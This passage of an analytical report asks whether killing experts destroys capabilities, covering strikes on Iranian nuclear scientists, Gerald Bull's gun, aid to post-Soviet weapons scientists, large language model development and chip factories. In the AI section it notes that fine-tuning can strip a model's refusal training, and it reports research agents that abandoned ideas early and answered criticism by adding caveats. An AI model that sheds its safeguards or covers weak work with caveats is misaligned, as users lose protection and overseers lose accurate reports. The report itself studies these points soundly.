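Destroyed sites are the best documented. The above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz is gone, and the two other plants operating in June 2025, at Natanz and Fordow, were at least badly damaged. Iran is not known to have enriched any uranium since. Lamson and his colleagues identified at least eleven sites linked to weapons work that attackers had hit since 2024. There are still large gaps in what is known about Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Before the June war Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if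 enriched further, and the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms are still in tunnels at Isfahan. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has.

The killings from 2010 to 2012 offer the best chance to separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of physical damage, because attackers killed four people and bombed no plants. The Stuxnet computer virus, which Iran blamed on Israel and the United States, did wreck about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but by 2013 Iran had about 19,000. Only one of the four, Ahmadi Roshan, worked at Natanz, so this growth shows that enrichment continued after his death but is weak evidence about the weapons research the others may have done. No killing is known to have reduced enrichment. It shrank after the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran cut its centrifuges to about 6,000, and grew again from 2019. As far as anyone knows,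 it stopped only when bombs hit the plants in 2025.

Evidence on whether recruits were deterred is partial and mixed. Israel's account suggests that the threats did not drive everyone out of the field. In March 2026 it bombed an underground compound near Tehran called Minzadehei, where, it said, a group of nuclear scientists had been working in secret since the June war. If that is true, people were doing weapons research within nine months of the deaths of eleven colleagues, though they may have been experienced scientists who could not leave rather than new recruits. Satellite pictures from September and October 2026 showed cars and lorries back at the site, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite photos show 'significant' renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site* (2026). The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad noted that such pictures cannot show what work is being done inside, and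 that nobody has independently verified Israel's description of the place.

Fear can also damage a nuclear programme even if nobody resigns. A senior Iranian official told The Telegraph that most surviving scientists no longer lived at home or taught, and that people from outside the programme had taken over their classes. Some distrusted their guards and asked for new ones. In August 2025 Iran hanged one of its scientists for passing information to Israel. Scientists in hiding cannot train students in university laboratories, and colleagues who suspect one another will share less. If this continues, Iran may lose more tacit knowledge by protecting the survivors than it lost through some of the deaths. The loss would be gradual, as when experts near retirement have nobody learning from them.

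The evidence cannot isolate the effect of lost knowledge. The Fogbank team knew that something was missing because its batches failed, and a shipyard could count its labour hours. But Iran had never produced a weapon, so there is no earlier performance to compare with that of its present staff. The killings also coincided with the bombing, and the inspectors who might have noticed a change have not returned to the bombed sites. The most recent estimates are of limited help because they concern different questions.

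Ephraim Asculai, who worked for the Israel Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years, said in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan* in November 2026 that Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge", along with most of the equipment. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran at Sciences Po in Paris, had given Salem and Shalev her assessment in April.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it covers |
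|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israeli officials, in Aziz | Two to three years | Delay from the June campaign as a whole |
| April 2026 | Grajewski, in Salem and Shalev | One to two years | Time to make a simple weapon once the war stopped, if Iran decided to |
| July 2026 | Shine, in Ynet | Weeks | Time to reach weapons capability, if Iran kept its enriched uranium and ran advanced centrifuges |
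| November 2026 | Asculai, in Arutz Sheva | Perhaps no more than two or three years | Further delay from the military damage |

None of them separates the effect of the deaths from that of the bombing. Asculai's remark comes closest, and it contradicts Zarka's claim that the whole group had disappeared. Asculai had as little access to the sites as anyone else, but an Israeli nuclear official has no obvious reason to play down what Israel achieved. Lamson thought the loss of expertise was real, but said the deaths and damage were easier to identify than their effect on what Iran could do.

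The inspectors' latest reports do not narrow the range. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its member states that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Its staff had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Iran had let them into nothing else. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025 and has never let it inspect. Two weeks later the Institute described fast tunnelling at a site between two nuclear complexes but acknowledged that the purpose was unclear, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites*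 (2026).

### Scientist targeting since 1944

Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 instances of what they call scientist targeting between 1944 and 2025. The term covers capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries, the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union, targeted people working on nine national nuclear programmes. The practice began in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Soviet Union raced to capture German scientists, partly to employ them. Since 1950 the main targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran, including some foreigners. In 1980 Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq.

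The two authors doubt that targeting scientists works. They think that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and that turning scientists into martyrs may strengthen support for the government and its nuclear ambitions. Their hundred cases are a limited test of this, because most are not killings and attackers usually target scientists alongside sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy or air raids. Attackers also choose programmes that already worry them, so these are not comparable with the ones they leave alone. The data are good evidence of how common the practice is and who uses it, but weaker evidence of what it achieves.

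Tobey reached a similar view before most of this had happened. He expected assassination to bring a modest gain at best, a possible delay that the attacker could deny having caused. He weighed this against retaliation, a smaller chance of a diplomatic settlement, and more difficulty for inspectors monitoring a covert programme. He also thought governments turned to assassination out of desperation, when they saw no military or diplomatic answer to a threat to their existence, and would then set aside legal and ethical doubts.

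His account of the costs has held up better than his account of the motive. In 2025 Israel gave up deniability and killed scientists during a military campaign, so the killings now supplemented military force instead of substituting for it. Citrinowicz thought Israel was seizing a strategic opportunity rather than responding to an imminent bomb. The warning about inspectors came true, although mainly because of the air raids on the plants. Iran kept inspectors away, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the killings had slowed its nuclear program.

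### Gerald Bull's gun

A project that depends on one person should be the easiest to stop by assassination. Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, spent his career on very large guns, and in the 1960s he used one in Barbados to fire probes into the upper atmosphere. From 1988 Iraq paid his Brussels company to design a gun with a barrel about 150 metres long, which he said would launch satellites. Iraq already had a smaller prototype when somebody shot Bull dead outside his Brussels flat on 22 March 1990. Many people suspect Mossad, but no court has convicted anyone.

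Bull's death probably did not end the project, though writers often say it did because Iraq never finished the gun. The suppliers kept working after the murder, and most of the barrel sections were already in Iraq when British customs officers seized others less than three weeks later. Those sections were at a port in north-east England, waiting to be shipped to Iraq disguised as pipes for the chemical industry. Other European countries intercepted more parts. In August Iraq invaded Kuwait and the UN imposed an embargo, and in 1991 UN inspectors had what remained of the gun destroyed.

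The seizures would probably have stopped the gun even if Bull had lived, since Iraq could not make such large parts itself. His death alone would have left Iraq with drawings, a prototype, much of the barrel and several engineers who had worked on it. It is unknown whether they could have finished without him, because they had less than three weeks to try before the seizures. His death may have had more effect on later work, because he promoted the idea as well as designing the gun, and no other government had much interest in enormous guns. Iraq's nuclear project, by contrast, had thousands of staff and a purpose that did not depend on any one of them.

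### Legal and moral objections

Critics of the killings argue that international humanitarian law forbids deliberately killing civilians. A professor who teaches reactor physics or studies weapons seems to be a civilian, and having dangerous knowledge is not the same as fighting. The objection is stronger for the killings before 2025, when Israel and Iran were not openly at war. Iran called the killing of Fakhrizadeh terrorism.

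Defenders of the killings reply that the protection does not cover members of the armed forces or civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Some of the dead belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the scientists were legitimate targets because their government called for Israel's elimination and they were helping it get the weapons to carry that out. He added that German and Japanese leaders would have killed the Manhattan Project's scientists if they could. Zarka said that Israel had killed the men for knowing how to turn uranium into a warhead, not for knowing physics. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law at Emory University, thought it too early to judge without knowing what each man did and what intelligence Israel had.

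Another objection is that such killing has no clear stopping point. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear arsenals in Geneva, asked whether the next step was to kill "students who study physics". His question is a practical one, because the aims that the Israeli source described in 2026 extended to people who might one day replace the dead. Deputies and students allow a programme to recover, so an attacker who wants the killings to be effective has a reason to widen them.

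The attacks also killed people who had no part in any programme. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, lists a strike on a Tehran flat on 20 June 2025 that killed a scientist and his wife and injured their daughter. It classes both of the dead as civilians. Another scientist's 17-year-old son died on the first night of the war. The scientist survived that night, but Israel killed him eleven days later.

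### Paid work for former weapons scientists

After 1991 the United States and its partners tried to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading without harming the people who had it. The Soviet collapse left thousands of weapons scientists in poor and unstable new states, where a foreign government might easily have outbid their employers. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons, and related programmes paid scientists to do civilian research. The International Science and Technology Center was founded in 1992 partly for this purpose. Agahi describes the aim as giving the scientists another use for their expertise, since nobody could make them forget it.

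The feared exodus of scientists to would-be nuclear states never happened, but nobody can say how much the programmes contributed, because there was no comparable group of scientists who went unpaid. The scientists kept their skills, and some of those skills stayed in use, so the programmes were better suited to keeping track of a capability than to eliminating it.

Iran could pose the same problem. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned in 2026 that if the government fell or the country became unstable, some of its scientists might sell their skills to other states or armed groups. Killing senior staff would not prevent this and might encourage it, since the survivors would have lost their protectors and any reason to feel safe at home. But the post-Soviet programmes depended on governments that had more weapons scientists than they could pay and were willing to let foreigners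 help. Iran's government wants its scientists at work and suspects foreign contacts of spying, so scientists could safely apply to a similar programme only with its approval.

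## Large language models and the people who build them

The weapons archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran was useful only to people who already understood weapons. A finished AI model is also a set of files, but a computer can run it and get results without an expert present.

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. During training, computers feed the model huge amounts of text and adjust the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret. Other companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

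The capability a company or country would lose if its AI experts died depends on whether it wanted to run a model it already had, adapt that model to a new purpose, or train a better one.

### Running a finished model

To run a model, a person needs its weights, some software and enough computing power, usually from specialised chips called GPUs. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, to researchers who asked for it, and they did not have to know how Meta had trained it to use it. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the accompanying code could run the model on only 16 GPUs.

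*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, gives an idea of what it costs to have a model attempt an expert's work. The institute had models try to break into a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, but neither finished the job.

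Like a PCR instrument, a model works without experienced staff, though they can make it run faster and more cheaply. The weights, however, do not wear out, and every copy is identical. The chips that run the model do wear out, so in the long run the capability depends on chip factories. AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and killing the developer would not remove the copies either.

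Closed models are more vulnerable than open ones because one company holds the weights. If everyone with access died, the weights would still be on the company's servers, but someone would have to gain legal and technical control of them.

### Adapting it

People adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training for a short time on examples of what they want, such as answers to medical questions. Most of the value comes from the weights, which already contain what the model learned in its long and expensive original training. Published papers and free software supply the procedure, and the computing usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did. For example, BigScience, an international group of researchers, trained an open model called BLOOM in 2022 and then fine-tuned it on many tasks at once to make BLOOMZ. People can also use fine-tuning to remove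 a developer's safeguards. AISI reports that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Experience helps most in choosing the examples and judging the result. A model may do better on a test only because its developers trained it on similar questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public tests. A beginner who looked only at the public score could wrongly believe that the adaptation had worked, though they would probably find out once people used the model.

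### Training a better one

Training a better model takes far more data, computing power and labor, and existing weights help less. Developers collect and clean the text, choose how large to make the model, train it on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and then train it further to follow instructions. Papers outline each stage, and free code exists for most of them.

Decisions about size show how quickly expert judgement can become public knowledge. The computation needed for training is roughly:

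computation = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text

Developers with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Until 2022, developers mostly used larger budgets for larger models rather than more text. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then trained hundreds of models of different sizes and found that the best balance was about 20 tokens for each weight. At that ratio, the formula becomes 120 × (number of weights)², so GPT-3's budget would have been better used to train a model with about 51 billion weights on about one trillion tokens.

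After DeepMind published the rule, anyone could apply it in a minute. But the developers of BLOOM had already started training a model with 176 billion weights, which would need about 3.5 trillion tokens under the rule. They had planned for at most 410 billion. According to *BLOOM* (2022), they responded by training it on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text. Developers have to choose a model's size before the final training run, and a mistake can waste the whole budget. So experienced teams run many small experiments first and judge which results will hold at a larger scale. Meta AI says that this research can use ten times as much computing power as the final run. Companies rarely publish the experiments that failed, so other groups may repeat them.

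Experienced staff also keep the training going. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs over about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and the team estimates that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. They also took more than 100 machines out of service. During BLOOM's training, one or two GPUs failed each week.

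A broken GPU is easy to recognise. It was harder to deal with the model's error on its training text, called the loss, which sometimes shot up for no obvious reason. Meta's engineers learned to go back to a saved copy from before the trouble and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. They used two internal measurements to choose a copy from which the run was likely to recover. They also tried a different method of adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they changed back. They left out some public text collections that seemed to make training unstable even in a much smaller model.

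Builders of the TEA laser had similar trouble working out why it would not fire, but Meta's engineers wrote down what they did. They published a 114-page logbook, which *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a programmers' forum, describes as months of round-the-clock work by nine people. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists several other public logbooks and recommends them for learning to deal with unstable runs. In August 2026 Argonne, an American national laboratory, taught the subject in a course. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, covered starting a run in about half an hour and keeping it running through crashes in an hour.

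So this skill is less tacit than it was in 2021, at least for training runs of the size that Meta described. The largest runs are now much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took 5 × 10^26 operations, more than a thousand times as many as OPT-175B, though Epoch calls the figure speculative. The people who know how runs of that size go wrong work for a few companies, which publish little about it.

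### How long it took to match GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best-documented case of other groups trying to match a leading model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of nine models, found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 and the first open model of similar quality, came 23 months after GPT-3.

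Meta's engineers did not have GPT-3's weights or, as far as anyone has reported, any help from its makers. They followed OpenAI's paper closely because copying a design that had worked reduced the risk of an unstable training run. Khariton had copied the American bomb for a similar reason. They trained their model, OPT, on public text, using software that the chip company Nvidia had released. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of sixteen standard language tests when given no examples, but fell further behind when both models had a few examples to learn from. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, later said that he would probably no longer call OPT a successful replication.

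Even so, a team working from a paper came close, which none of Collins's laser builders had managed. Software is easier to copy than a laser. Two groups running the same code on the same data do nearly the same thing, but laser builders following the same circuit diagram may put the capacitor in different places. Developers can also see the loss after every step and compare the finished model with published scores, so they know early on whether they have gone wrong.

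Only a small part of the 23 months was relearning. The training run took two months, and Meta also had to decide that the project was worth the cost. Cottier (2022) concludes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that the main obstacle to matching GPT-3 was access to enough computing power. In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) adds that the cost fell sharply over those two years, as chips improved and more information and free software became available, but that only well-funded companies and large collaborations had built such models. Meta's team also included people who had trained large language models before, so the 23 months do not measure how long beginners would need.

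### Why a four-month lag does not measure relearning

Open-weight models are now much closer to the leading models. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the best model of any kind. On average, that date was four months earlier.

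Epoch counts a model as level with another if random variation in the tests could plausibly explain its lower score. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter standard.

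The true gap may be longer. Besides the problem with public tests, Epoch can score only the models it can test, and the leading companies do not always release their best ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since early 2025. It also argues that simple, standardised test conditions give an incomplete picture, because developers train models to work with more elaborate software.

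Estimates of the lag in hacking skills are similar or slightly longer. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months on its own measure of hacking skills.

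These figures compare experts with other experts. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, have hundreds of trained staff who have built several generations of models. When a competitor shows that something is possible, they can try it the same week on computers they already have. If everyone who knew how to train models died, their successors would first have to learn what those employees know.

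The followers also learn from leaders who are still working. They read new papers, hire people, study new products and can train their models on a better model's answers (distillation). In 2026 The Decoder reported a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking tasks but was well behind the leading American models. The article suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. If so, the lag is short partly because the leaders keep producing better models. If the leaders were killed, their successors could still learn from the last models released, but those models would not improve.

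DeepSeek's history is a closer test of whether inexperienced staff can build a strong model. A Chinese hedge fund set up the company in 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that he mostly hired recent graduates and doctoral students. In January 2025, about eighteen months after its founding, DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best publicly available model on several tests of mathematics and programming. However, the fund already had experience running thousands of GPUs, and the graduates had studied under people who worked in the field.

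Livermore's physicists, who lacked only experience, took two and a half years to achieve their first successful nuclear test. Together with the DeepSeek and OPT cases, this suggests that able people from neighbouring fields, given enough chips, would need one to three years to learn to build large language models. That is a rough guess, because in all three cases someone who already knew the work was alive and could have helped.

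### Hired teams, stolen files and DeepSeek's papers

Technology companies behave as if much of the knowledge stays with their staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own models, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license its technology. That August Google rehired two well-known researchers who had left to found Character.AI, in a deal with the start-up reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Neither Microsoft nor Google needed the start-ups' model weights, since both already had access to better models. But the prices are poor evidence of how much the teams knew, because hiring a team can also avoid the merger review that a takeover might face and keep the people away from competitors.

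Meta is a better case because it released models before and after a large change in staff. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. That summer it hired several dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors, reportedly paying a few of them $100 million or more. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, against 157.7 for the best model OpenAI had released by then. Meta had plenty of computing power in both years, so the new staff probably made a large difference in less than a year. But it also reorganised its AI work and spent much more on it.

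Trade-secret cases usually concern files as well as people. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before he was due to start at OpenAI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems. The companies evidently thought documents contained much of the important knowledge. In Collins's terms, this knowledge is at most relational, and it would survive the staff's deaths if anyone could open the files and understand them.

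DeepSeek is an example of how much a company can publish about building a model. Its December 2024 paper on a model called V3 describes the design and training in detail. The paper puts the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later, the company released the weights of R1 with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason through problems, including two approaches that had failed. Collins had recommended that physicists publish their failures too. Within days, university researchers reported that they had reproduced the main effect in much smaller models.

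DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or the full code used to train it. Within about a week of R1's release, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, started a public project to reconstruct both. The main idea could therefore spread through a paper, while knowledge of how to choose and prepare the data, which took most of the trial and error, largely stayed in the company. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that knowledge is in its files and how much only its staff could explain.

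### Whether the models can do the research

Unlike a chemist's equipment, an AI model can answer questions about how to build AI models and write the code for it. If models have learned enough of their makers' skill, killing those experts would do less to erase the capability.

The developers' own figures suggest rapid progress. Anthropic (September 2026) said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026) said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported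 in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

Both companies have a commercial reason to report high figures, and nobody outside can check them. The figures also cover teams of experienced researchers using the models. When an expert glances at a result and redirects the model, the expert may be supplying judgement that successors would lack.

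In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that help. They took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet published, so the answers could not be on the internet or in a model's training data. For each question, they gave an AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work through a long task by itself, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

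Human experts rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same ideas that the human researchers started with, but tested them on tiny or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent.

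Yet the agents did all the engineering. They set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented GPUs that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Meta's engineers did similar work in 2021 when they trained OPT, though on a far larger scale.

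Two papers are a small sample, and the graders already had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures were probably not specific to Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

The agents did best when they had a clear target. Kirgis and colleagues cite several studies in which AI systems beat human experts at tasks with an automatic score, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. People trying to recreate an earlier model would have such a target, because they could compare their version with the original's published scores. Like the Fogbank team, they could at least tell when an attempt had failed, so they would need less of the judgement that the agents lacked than people trying to build something new. The models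 may therefore be more useful for recovering a lost capability than for advancing beyond it, provided that the survivors still have models and chips.

### Models as teachers

Most successors would ask a model for help rather than hand it the whole job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind of help in another field. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to complete five laboratory tasks without a teacher, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

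Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, meaning people with AI were less likely to succeed, to 2.62 times. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

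The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer models now outperform.

The participants' behaviour suggests why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. In the most technical task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, and the AI group grew less confident in the help between weeks two and eight.

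A model could probably teach AI development better than it teaches biology. Training a language model doesn't take steady hands, and a computer can run a suggestion at once and return an error message if it fails. A model can also do much of the work itself, as the agents in the Kirgis experiment did, while Hong's participants had to carry out every instruction by hand. But beginners would still be unable to spot bad answers. If a model gives up good ideas too early, a beginner who relies on it is unlikely to notice, because noticing takes experience that both of them lack.

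## Advanced chip factories

AI models run on chips that wear out, and few factories can make replacements. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, is the main producer of the most advanced ones. If everyone who worked in one of its factories died, the machines, their stored settings and the written procedures would remain. New staff could probably use them to make some working chips. How many, and for how long, would depend on how much of the factory's performance came from things nobody had recorded or understood.

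### Hundreds of steps

Factories make many chips at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines add a layer of material, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and then start on the next layer. Intel (1998) counted 300 to 500 steps in its process and noted that wafers return to some parts of the factory more than twenty times. The most advanced processes now have more steps.

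The yield is the share of chips that work, and small faults at each step can lower it sharply. If each of 400 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed and the faults are independent, the yield is 0.999^400, or about 67%. If each step leaves 99.5% unharmed, the yield falls to about 13%. Intel's journal put typical yields at 40% in 1975 and 85% in 1997.

Engineers cannot calculate all the right settings in advance, because a change at one step can affect many others, so they run wafers, measure them, adjust something and run more. A mistake at an early step may show up only when they test the finished chips weeks later, and then they have to work out which step caused it. Some causes are easy to overlook. Intel's engineers found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water affected their chips, and the length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect. Builders of the TEA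 laser had similar trouble with a wire.

A chip factory can therefore lose its skill in both of the ways described earlier. Yield can fall gradually, just as labour hours gradually rose at Lockheed, or one wrong condition can ruin every chip, as the lack of an impurity ruined Fogbank.

### Intel's identical factories

In the 1980s, yields at Intel dropped whenever it moved a new process from the factory that had developed it to a high-volume factory. Staff called this the "Intel U", after its shape on a graph. The receiving engineers usually used the move to install newer machines or improve the recipe. With one generation of chips, two factories that had done this needed several months of emergency work to catch up with a third. With the next generation, matching the original yield took about a year. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) blamed the lost output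 on uncontrolled innovation by engineers.

In the early 1990s Intel adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", which required engineers setting up a new production line to reproduce everything in the old one that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They could make an exception only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. They then compared the two lines at four levels: the gases, temperatures and pressures going into each machine, the result of each step, small test structures on the wafer, and the finished chips. If something did not match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, since that might disturb something nobody was measuring.

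Many engineers disliked the policy. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader recalled that when the 21 people at a meeting asked to vote on it, he told them he had 22 votes. He said Intel's factories even had the same paint and tiles and called this "the McDonald's way". The journal's paper on the method was more moderate and advised against spending money to match things that could not affect the chips.

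Intel reported that two new factories matched the yield of the original, and that by the late 1990s new ones routinely did so from their first test wafer. When one line had a subtle fault in its metal wiring, engineers had only two differences to investigate. Within a week they found the cause, a typing error in a recipe. The paper estimated that finding it would have taken many weeks under the old method. Intel was judging its own policy, but the comparison with its earlier transfers is fair because the same company was doing the same kind of work.

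Copy Exactly! therefore let Intel transfer knowledge that nobody had identified, because engineers who copy every bend in a pipe do not need to know which bends matter. If Y-12 had still had its old Fogbank line, staff who copied it this closely would probably have reproduced the impurity without knowing about it.

The method needs a working original, however, and Intel had living experts at both sites. Engineers from each site inspected both lines, and joint teams managed every change. People who inherited a factory from dead colleagues could still follow the rule by changing nothing, which would help until a part wore out and its supplier no longer made an identical one. The paper also warned against using the method to develop new processes, so it offers no way to produce the next generation of chips.

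### TSMC's engineers in Arizona

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build a factory in the United States, and it planned to start production in Arizona in late 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said that too few workers had the expertise to install the equipment (Shilov 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). TSMC was already sending hundreds of people from Taiwan. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a plan to send more than 500, including contract technicians (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to Send More Taiwanese Workers to U.S.*).

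The shortage was of people who could install delicate machines in an extremely clean building, and some of the people with that skill were contractors. People outside a chipmaker therefore hold part of its capability. Similarly, a 2024 press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki said that TSMC could rely on decades of relationships with suppliers in Taiwan but had to build everything from the ground up in Arizona.

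Progress was fast once the machines were in place. The factory produced its first trial wafers in April 2024 (Silicon UK, *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*). That October, the head of TSMC's American business said its yield was 4% better than that of comparable factories in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). This was the company's own claim about trial production, which can go better than volume production. But in July 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said Arizona's yields were still "as good as" those of the company's flagship factory in Taiwan (The Korea Times, *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips*, 2026). By then the factory was also contributing to profits (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

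The transfer therefore caused about a year of delay, and yields matched Taiwan's about six months after the first wafers. This is good evidence that a mature process can move quickly with the people who know it. It doesn't show how long the move would take without them, or how much of the work in Arizona still depends on staff from Taiwan.

Huang also explained that TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan because research and factory staff have to work closely together while production is increasing. The company considers moving a process abroad only after it has stabilised. If TSMC lost its people in Taiwan, the Arizona factory could probably go on making the chips it already makes, but it would receive no new processes.

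### China's copy of a Dutch machine

The hardest machines to replace are the lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each costs about $250 million and weighs 180 tons. Inside, a laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second to make the light, and mirrors focus it. The German firm Zeiss takes months to produce the mirrors. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and says the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

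Under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, which has been trying to build its own. In 2019 China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. By early 2025 a team that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. When Reuters described it that December, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

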